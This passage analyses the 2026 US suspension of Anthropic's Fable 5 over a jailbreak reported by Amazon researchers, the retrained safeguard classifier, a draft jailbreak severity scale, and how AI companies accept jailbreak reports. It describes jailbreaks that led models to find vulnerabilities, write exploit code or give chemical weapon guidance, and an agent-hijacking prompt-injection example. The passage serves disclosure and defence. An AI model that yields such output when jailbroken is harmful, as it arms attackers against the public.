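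According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June ordering it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order was an export control, which The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains as a restriction on who can receive or use a technology. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of such controls on AI and suggests that AI companies may now need ways to establish their users' nationality.

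Anthropic had no reliable way to do that, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The last reply came just before 9:58pm, and the first error came a minute later, just over four and a half hours after the letter.

Nobody could have withdrawn OpenSSL in 2003 the way Fable 5 was suspended, because the copies were on other people's machines. But the suspension cut off harmless users and attackers alike. It also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to find and repair flaws, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5.

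The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the negotiations had made "significant progress" and noted the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services the next day, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow.

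### Who told whom

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic did not say who had found the bypass. It later credited researchers at Amazon in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls were lifted. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and takes part in Project Glasswing.

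Somebody then told the government, but Anthropic did not say who in either account. Amazon may have gone to officials directly, officials may have asked for the report, or a third party may have passed it on.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic had the report before the government acted. On the evening of 12 June, the company wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive, but did not say when it had received the report or who had sent it. It also complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", so the written report probably came from someone else, and Amazon is the obvious candidate.

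The times don't show whether Anthropic saw the report before the letter came. Willison was quoting Anthropic's statement by 9:01pm. If Anthropic first saw the report after the letter, it read the report, checked the findings against other models and wrote its response within three hours and 40 minutes. That is fast, but possible for flaws the company called "relatively simple".

Anthropic also seems to have changed its wording afterwards. In the version Willison copied, the company describes reviewing "the report", but the version now on its website refers to "a report that we believe is the basis" of the directive. The newer wording leaves open the possibility that the government had seen something Anthropic had not.

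Whatever the order of events, Anthropic could have had at most three days' notice, unless Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 before its release. OpenSSL had 30 days before Brumley and Boneh published, and five AI companies had 50 days before CERT/CC's notice in 2025. In both cases a coordinator contacted the people who could make the repair and had no power to do anything else. The US government had the power to stop Anthropic from offering Fable 5, though it could not repair the model itself.

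### How serious the bypass was

The government has given few public reasons. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security authorities and gave no details of the concern. Lutnick's letter of 26 June was about the progress of the talks.

A reasonable case for the order can still be made. Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought unsafe for general release. On the third day, officials learned that one technique worked, but a demonstration shows only the minimum a technique can achieve. They could not know whether it would also work on harder targets, and millions of people already had access to Fable 5. This is a reconstruction, and the government may have had other reasons.

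Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. That argument would not have applied to a universal jailbreak, like the one that CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recalls from ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic wrote that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and that no tester had found one.

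The claim that the bypass gave attackers nothing new is based on Anthropic's own comparison. In it, many weaker models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, on the one piece of exploit code, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

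If Anthropic ran the comparison fairly, Amazon's results gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also help find flaws that are harder to detect than the ones Amazon reported. To rule that out, Anthropic would have had to try the technique on software whose flaws only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it described covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

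The exploit code is awkward for Anthropic too. On 12 June the company mentioned only a small number of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It first mentioned the code in its account of 30 June, where it still called the whole finding "routine defensive cybersecurity work". But a few days later it published a list of blocked uses that classes exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic made an exception for finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find, but not for writing exploits, even if other models can write them too. So by Anthropic's own rules, Fable 5 should have refused to write the code, even if the result was harmless.

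Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a secondhand account of CAISI's opinion, which Anthropic wrote at the end of a negotiation with CAISI's parent department. Tom's Hardware also reported that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, which supports Anthropic's claim that a review took place but not its account of the findings. If that account is accurate, one part of the Commerce Department thought the safeguards were very strong two weeks after another part had found them inadequate. Both could be right, since strong safeguards can still have a gap.

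Better outside evidence came in July from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, but the test did not break the safeguards of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, has publicly criticised how AI companies handle jailbreak reports, so he had no obvious motive to flatter Anthropic. But FAR.AI published the results four weeks after the repair, so they are weak evidence about the safeguards in place on 12 June.

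On the evidence available, Anthropic was probably right that Amazon's findings were minor. That doesn't make the order unreasonable when it was issued, because most of this evidence appeared later and much of it came from Anthropic.

### The retrained classifier

Anthropic repaired the gap by training an improved classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Suppose a classifier scores how suspicious each request is and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier gets answers only to requests in the margin,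 which Anthropic didn't much mind answering. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique worked only on requests within the margin.

The list of blocked uses shows who pays for the margin. Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four categories:

- It prohibits uses such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems.
- It also blocks high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission.
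- It allows many low-risk requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them.
- It intends to allow benign work such as debugging, though the classifiers sometimes block that by mistake.

Research on SSL and TLS is in the low-risk category. A student who asked Fable 5 to help repeat Brumley and Boneh's measurements might well trigger the classifier.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company wrote, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Nobody outside the company has published a test of that figure. Anthropic also did not say how many attempts it had made or how often the technique had worked before the repair. A rate for one technique does not show how well the classifier handles variations on it. Even so, the public knows far more about this repair than about any that followed CERT/CC's notice in 2025,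 because Anthropic named the model, dated the change and gave a success rate.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Unless its own safeguards block the request, someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same result. The repair therefore prevents little harm from the findings in the report. It is more useful against the danger Anthropic had played down, that someone would try the technique on harder software, where Fable 5 could find vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 would miss.

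The classifier now also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic acknowledged without giving a figure. A hypothetical example shows why even a small error rate matters. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and a new classifier catches every such attempt but also flags 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 50 harmless requests would get a weaker answer for each attempt at misuse it stopped.

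Blinding slowed a web server by a few percent. The slowdown was tiny and equal for every visitor, nobody got a worse answer, and an administrator could measure it and buy a faster machine. The classifier doesn't affect most users, but it greatly hinders some, mainly programmers and security staff, whose honest work most resembles an attack and who can't pay to avoid the problem.

The two repairs also differ in how far developers can reduce their side effects. OpenSSL's first blinding patch had a bug that gave some threaded programs meaningless results, and the developers fixed it without weakening the protection. Anthropic can train a more accurate classifier and has promised to keep refining this one. At any given level of accuracy, however, it can reduce false alarms only by letting more harmful requests through.

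When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, a change it admitted was unpopular with customers. OpenSSL's developers, by contrast, needed no data about websites' visitors to repair their library.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Security engineers have had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software flaws since the 2000s. It scores a flaw from 0 to 10 using facts such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much damage it allows. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues from a security practitioner's point of view that when nobody can ever fully solve a class of problem, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first.

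Anthropic published an early draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, soon after Fable 5 returned. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the draft on 3 July. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
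|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort separates the technique from a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
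| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain, the first axis, is easy to confuse with ease of weaponisation, the third. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the jailbreak supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces many false leads scores lower on capability gain because an expert still has to pick out the real leads.

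The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total to one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Addition makes sense on a scale like that. If every point stood for a tripling of risk, a jailbreak with scores $G$, $B$, $E$ and $D$ on the four axes would carry a risk proportional to

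$$3^{\,G+B+E+D}$$

so that one extra point on any axis would triple it. (The factor of three is only an illustration.)

This arithmetic would give a famous, easy and broad jailbreak a high total even if its capability gain, $G$, were zero, for example because a search engine could supply the same help. Anthropic therefore added a rule that if $G=0$, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

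An assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that the vendor can't block soon. The draft is unclear on whether an assessor may also raise a CJS-0 that came from the zero-gain rule.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's report scores zero or close to it on capability gain, and the finding that took Fable 5 offline for 19 days would rank as informational or low. If the scale had been in use in June, the government could still have disputed the score, but officials would have had to say whether they thought the technique was more powerful, broader or easier to use than Anthropic did.

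### The moving baseline

Anthropic illustrated the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library that became public in December 2021 and affected a huge number of systems. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker no advantage and would rate CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing.

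Log4Shell has kept its CVSS score of 10, the maximum. The basic CVSS score describes the flaw, which doesn't change when attackers get better tools. An optional adjustment does take their tools into account, but in the opposite direction from the jailbreak rating. It lowers the score while nobody has a working exploit, and the score rises once one is in circulation. Both approaches make sense, because new attack tools make a software flaw easier to exploit but a jailbreak less necessary.

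There is a good argument for Anthropic's approach. An attacker will use whatever is easiest, so blocking one model from giving help that other models give freely protects nobody and inconveniences honest users. Working on such jailbreaks also leaves a company less time for dangerous ones.

This reasoning causes trouble when several companies use it at once. CERT/CC's 2025 notice described one jailbreak that worked on eight services. Each vendor could have scored the jailbreak's capability gain as zero because it also worked on the other seven, and all eight could have left it unrepaired. CERT/CC instead thought the risk was greater because so many services shared the weakness. The CJS scale has no axis for the number of vendors affected, since breadth counts the attacks a jailbreak allows. One remedy would be to score a shared jailbreak as if all the affected models were a single product,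 and ask what attackers could still do if every vendor repaired it.

What counts as an available tool also matters. Anthropic's draft includes weaker AI models and other "publicly deployed resources", but it does not specify whether that covers a rival's model only when used as its vendor intends, or also when jailbroken. Given FAR.AI's results, the difference is large. If anyone can break Grok 4.5's safeguards for under $300, a generous assessor could treat everything that model can provide as already public, and the least careful vendor would set the standard for the rest.

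A moving baseline also means that a rating goes out of date. A CJS level needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared. Otherwise, a reader two years later will not know whether "low" meant that the jailbreak was weak or that other tools already offered the same capability. A moving baseline could also reward delay, since a vendor that takes long enough over a repair may see the severity fall without doing anything.

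Discoverability also changes, and a finder can cause the change. A jailbreak scores zero on that axis while a trusted finder keeps it secret, and gets the full score once it is public. This fits Culp's 2001 argument that publication arms attackers. It also means a vendor can truthfully tell a researcher that publishing would make the flaw more severe, even if the vendor has done nothing about it for months.

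### Vendors as their own graders

Anthropic proposed to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks, including those that researchers submit through its reporting programme. For the most severe, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying provisional defences as soon as it had itself confirmed the severity.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave had complained about such arrangements in general. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others, yet the two wrote that companies contest severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. A severity scale could help researchers in that position, because a vendor that wants to call a finding minor has to say on which axis it scores low, but it could also make the vendor's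 opinion look like a measurement.

The floor rule is a weaker protection than it looks. It stops a company from lowering a score after calculating it, but the company still chooses the input scores. The most important input, capability gain, is hard for outsiders to check because, unlike the vendor, they usually can't test what the model can do without its safeguards.

Software vendors also score the flaws in their own products under CVSS, and they have the same incentive to give low scores. But outsiders can often get a copy of the software and reproduce the attack, and the US National Vulnerability Database has often published its own score beside the vendor's. For Fable 5, the nearest equivalent to a second assessor was CAISI, whose assessment reached the public through Anthropic. If CAISI published its own scores, readers could see where they differed from a vendor's.

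In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with jailbreaks graded by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Ferreira's short description doesn't mention discoverability, but the Forum may still have included it. The clearest change is that an industry body is proposing the scale instead of a single company, which gives it a better chance of wide adoption, though the companies behind it are still among those whose models it would grade.

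## Where a jailbreak can be reported, and under what conditions

Amazon's researchers presumably knew whom to contact at Anthropic about the Fable 5 bypass, because the two companies work together. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such connection. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach personal contacts on the right teams to get their findings noticed.

Few companies invite these reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a retitled version of their survey of 264 AI vendors, compared the kinds of flaw that disclosure policies accept. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope 90% of the time, prompt injection 71% and jailbreaks 27%. Only 17% of the vendors specified which AI reports they wanted. Another 44% did not mention AI reports, and 39% rejected them or had no reporting channel. The vendors that specified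 what they wanted were typically model developers, the companies able to repair a jailbreak, but jailbreaks were among the flaws that vendors most often excluded.

### What each company accepts

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws, for safety problems but excluded jailbreaks. Some of its examples of what it excludes are trivial, such as a model that uses rude language or repeats what anyone could find with a search engine. It makes exceptions, case by case, for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Brumley and Boneh could have met the remediation condition in 2003 because they could name blinding as the remedy, but someone who reports a jailbreak usually has only the prompt and no remedy to suggest.

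OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks in a private programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) made a temporary bounty for biological misuse permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). For the round that opened in April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* page required a participant to find one prompt that made the model answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. The NDA covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A narrow jailbreak for chemical weapons would not qualify, however dangerous.

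Anthropic has at least five routes for reporting jailbreaks, and their conditions differ. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of its models, but the company invites people to email jailbreaks to its user safety team. The rules of its public bounty, dated May 2026, also exclude jailbreaks and give a different email address for reporting them.

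The third route is a bounty for universal jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for breaking a safeguard classifier the company had not yet released. When that round closed in May 2025, Anthropic moved the participants to a new round for Claude Opus 4. Both rounds were by invitation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that bar participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's consent.

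The fourth is a web form, which Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers to anyone who has identified a universal jailbreak for biological threats. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks that people see on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave overlook this form when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak to developers. They are still right about OpenAI, and about narrow or chemical jailbreaks. On the help page that offers the form, Anthropic does not mention a reward, promise a reply, or explain whether the finder may publish.

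Anthropic opened the newest route, a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, after it restored the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe unusually open terms. Anyone can submit without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors, but the programme pays nothing.

Anthropic is much more open about cyber jailbreaks than about biological ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, since the government had just taken Fable 5 offline. The timing fits their explanation, but the dangers also differ. Once somebody reveals a software flaw, its maker can repair the software, but there is no comparable repair once somebody reveals instructions for making a pathogen.

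Google has kept jailbreaks out of its bounties for years. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were "already possible with other tools", much as Anthropic's severity scale later scored such jailbreaks zero. Google launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* noted that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues were outside its scope. Google asks people to report these inside the product instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they could not describe the method that had produced it, and Google sent no acknowledgement.

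Meta pays for reports of privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gave an email address for jailbreak reports in a contact file valid until June 2026, and kept these reports separate from its paid bounty. The company promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to take every report seriously. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the jailbreak address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

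Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence, because a record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. As evidence, they point out that OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability. This shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that any company leaves reports unread for that reason rather than because it has too few staff to read them.

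| Channel | Who may report | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other vendors? | Who grades severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Applicants it accepts | No, under the NDA | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Invited researchers | Only with consent, even after a repair | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, biological form | Anyone | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |
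| Anthropic, cyber programme | Anyone | Yes, with agreed timing | Yes | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale |
| Google, in-product feedback | Any user | Not stated | Not stated | Google |
| xAI (SpaceXAI), safety email | Anyone | Not stated | Not stated | SpaceXAI |

### Confidentiality and the second vendor

An embargo ends, but the companies have announced no end date for the NDAs that cover the weapons bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object to the effect this has when a jailbreak works on several companies' models.

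Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on both ChatGPT and Gemini, joins OpenAI's bounty program and submits it. The prompt and the finding are now confidential, and OpenAI could treat telling Google as a breach of contract. Google then learns of the jailbreak only if OpenAI passes it on or someone else finds it. OpenAI may fix ChatGPT while an attacker who has found the same prompt can keep using it on Gemini. A researcher who refuses to sign the confidentiality agreement can warn Google, but gives up the reward and, for biological jailbreaks, has no obvious way to reach OpenAI.

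The wording that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote partly supports them, but they call the legal position ambiguous and cite no case in which a company punished someone for warning a competitor. In its general disclosure policy, Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each of them. It promises that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures" about other companies' services, and it repeated the promise in its bounty rules of May 2026. But both documents are about ordinary security flaws. It is unclear whether the promise outweighs the agreement that participants in the weapons bounty sign, and few of them would risk $25,000 by relying on it.

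The agreements can leave the company itself free to warn others. In its public bounty, Anthropic reserves the right to share reports with third parties who can help fix a flaw. Christey and Wysopal's failed 2002 standard would have required such warnings. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic committed to giving them when it announced its weapons bounty. The finder is therefore barred by the NDA from warning the second vendor, and no one else has publicly committed to doing so.

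The companies have a good reason for some secrecy, because a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons stays dangerous until every affected developer has fixed its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let companies keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret. But they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait, and to notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

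I think this proposal addresses nearly all of the safety concern. Companies would mainly lose control over their reputations, since a researcher could reveal that a model had failed. But every additional recipient could leak the report, as somebody leaked CERT/CC's draft note in 2003. An exception for other developers would be safer if it named a security contact at each company.

Strict terms can also drive people away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation about its faults. One Hacker News commenter interested in OpenAI's biological bounty thought an NDA was a lot to ask in that field. These are a few reactions, and nobody has published how many qualified people stay out. But a researcher who stays out may post the jailbreak on social media without warning any vendor.

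### Why jailbreaks don't fit an ordinary bounty

Companies also say they turn jailbreaks away because fixing one is unlike patching software. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contrasts a security flaw, where somebody has to close a loophole, with an abuse risk, which is "often inherent to product features". For example, a chatbot that can explain chemistry to students can also explain some of it to a poisoner. Google usually responds to an abuse risk by making misuse harder at scale while keeping the feature, and it considers jailbreaks a long-term problem that needs several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

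Even if Google is right about repairs, its argument is mainly a reason not to pay for each jailbreak. The company could still give finders a form with room to describe the method, confirm receipt, and pass serious reports to the people who train the safeguards. Its existing button is adequate for reporting an offensive answer but almost useless for reporting a universal jailbreak.

The number of reports is a more practical difficulty. Anthropic explained that it limited its weapons bounty to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. OpenAI filters reports on a different problem, prompt injection, by requiring an attack to work at least half the time. That rule keeps out flukes, but it also excludes some real threats. If a planted instruction hijacks an AI agent 40% of the time and five agents read it independently, the chance that it hijacks at least one is

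$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

In *From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tried to identify which parts of software disclosure could work for AI jailbreaks. They drew on the NCSC's existing guidance for software and, as Professional Security reported, on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

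Their advice is mostly about procedure, and a software company could follow it almost word for word. A developer should define what counts as a success, look for and deal with weaknesses itself before opening a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by numbering them. Infosecurity Magazine also reported their warnings that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

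The officials left the harder questions open. They asked how developers should repair a weak safeguard, whereas CERT/CC knew what the repair was in 2003. They also asked how anyone can judge how severe a weakness is without knowing where a deployer will use the model, how companies should handle attacks that transfer between models, and how public a programme should be.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first issued its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from what it calls behavioural flaws, which include most weaknesses in safeguards as well as problems such as flattery, manipulation and bad responses to users in distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer of a behavioural flaw before publishing. It considers whether a repair is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time,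 and whether publicity would help people choose a safer product.

A small number of severe jailbreaks count as security vulnerabilities. They include universal jailbreaks and those that help with serious cyber or biological attacks. For these, Transluce generally tells the developer first and sets a limit on how long it will wait. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

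This division makes sense because an article about a chatbot that flatters its users gives an attacker little and may help a parent or an employer, while a published universal jailbreak mostly helps people who want to misuse the model. But Transluce's definition requires that a specific technical fix exist and be feasible. Some universal jailbreaks may have no such fix, and those are the ones for which a developer most needs private warning. Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example, so it probably intends to give notice of them anyway.

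Transluce also makes an exception for evaluations where it has signed an NDA to get special access to a model. Its staff would still try to follow the spirit of the policy, but the contract could prevent them from warning a second vendor. An independent evaluator can therefore face the same restriction as a bounty hunter, even if it has published its own rules.

### Permission to look

Brumley and Boneh attacked a free copy of OpenSSL installed on their own machines, so they did not need the OpenSSL project's permission. A researcher cannot install a hosted model such as Gemini or Claude and has to test it on the company's computers, usually through an account whose terms forbid attempts to obtain harmful answers. The company can close the account and might, in principle, sue.

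Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Meta promises not to sue these researchers or complain to the police, and mentions the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Anthropic makes a similar promise. Both companies keep the right to decide for themselves whether the researcher complied.

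The protection is less certain for jailbreaks. Anthropic protects research done "in accordance with this Policy", but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, even though Anthropic asks for jailbreaks on the same page. A cautious university lawyer would want the promise to cover jailbreaks explicitly, although it would be odd for Anthropic to sue someone who had accepted its invitation. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence to the policy.

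Longpre and Appel propose a broader remedy in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which introduced a 2025 paper by 34 specialists in AI, law, security and policy. They want companies to take legal action only if there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules. That would replace the company's discretion with a test that an outsider could apply. The paper includes legal wording that companies can adopt. Longpre and Appel also point out that ordinary terms of service, such as bans on reverse engineering or automated data collection, can deter honest research when a company interprets them broadly.

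Transluce may publish without advance notice if a developer offers no reasonable safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers. This puts some pressure on companies, but a student with a jailbreak and a personal account cannot make that threat credibly the way a well-known evaluator can.

### Sending one report to everyone

Someone who wants to warn a dozen companies today has to find each company's reporting channel and fill in a separate form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimated in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that this could take a day or more. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that the systems asked for different information, classified harms differently and had different rules on anonymity and publication, so a report written for one company is of little use to the next.

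Longpre and Appel proposed that anyone who finds a flaw fill in a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and, if the flaw is in a model's answers, gives figures for how often it occurs. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then send the report to everyone affected, including companies that supply data or build products on the model.

FLARE-AI, which Zhu and colleagues released in July 2026, is a working version of the first part and the beginning of the second. They designed it with 49 experts from 32 organisations, and consulted Anthropic, Google and CERT among others. The finder sees only the questions relevant to the case, up to about 30, of which six are required. The system then suggests developers, coordinators and databases to send the report to, and the finder chooses among them. It also produces a file that other programs can read. One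 early question is about child sexual abuse material, which FLARE-AI does not accept, and the system directs the finder to the authorities instead.

FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as feeding reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but Zhu and colleagues write more cautiously that only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports automatically. For the rest, the finder gets a list of recipients and a file to download. This saves most of the form-filling, but the finder still has to deliver the file, and the recipient may not open it. Advising on the design did not commit companies to act on the reports FLARE-AI sends them.

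The Frontier Model Forum provides a different kind of route, an agreement it brokered that lets member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks with each other. Anthropic's older statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, called for roughly this, asking developers to tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. In principle, the agreement solves the problem of informing a second vendor, since OpenAI could pass on a finding that the researcher isn't allowed to share.

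How often members do so is not public, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures. A finder cannot submit anything to the Forum's exchange or check whether a report went through it. An agreement among members also does not help a developer outside the Forum. CERT/CC's 2025 notice about two jailbreaks covered services from DeepSeek and Mistral as well as the large American companies.

Finders can also sell jailbreaks to a company called 0DIN. According to its *Program Scope*, 0DIN runs a bounty for flaws in many vendors' models and pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards. A finder can be paid there for a jailbreak that Google or Meta would turn away. But the price is at most a fiftieth of OpenAI's top reward, so 0DIN is unlikely to attract people who can break the best-defended models.

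Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse that would combine these functions. It would check finders' identities, grade every jailbreak on one scale with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the developers finance, and release statistics on how long each repair took. No existing body does all of this. Both have an interest in the plan, since they have spent years finding jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation might well be a candidate for some of the work. But the plan would take grading away from the companies, which have a larger interest in the grades.

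### The same report in 2003

Brumley and Boneh sent one report and left the rest to a coordinator, which is what FLARE-AI's designers want AI researchers to be able to do. Even so, the report did not reach every affected vendor in time. Most makers of finished products had a day's notice, GnuTLS's developers heard a month late, and CERT/CC recorded no notice to stunnel or mod_ssl.

A form like FLARE-AI's would probably have caught the last of these mistakes. It suggests recipients based on the report's content and shows the finder the list, so Brumley and Boneh would surely have noticed that stunnel was missing. It would have helped less with GnuTLS, because someone would have needed a record of which products were built on libgcrypt.

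AI developers are easier to reach than the vendors of 2003 because there are far fewer of them. A dozen companies make most of the well-known chatbots. Companies that build products on those models are harder to reach. Longpre and Appel warn that companies often put a model into a product without telling the public, so nobody can list everyone who might need a report. CERT/CC's 2025 notice had no entry even for Microsoft.

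Researchers should also notify all affected AI companies at the same time, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. Telling the library makers first made sense in 2003 because other vendors depended on their patches, but Google can start fixing a jailbreak without waiting for OpenAI's fix. Simultaneous notice would have given X as much time as the companies told first had in 2025.

FLARE-AI's suggested recipients can include the AI Incident Database, which is public. Its editors might hold back the details of an unfixed jailbreak, but a finder would be wise to remove public databases from the list until the developers have had time to act.

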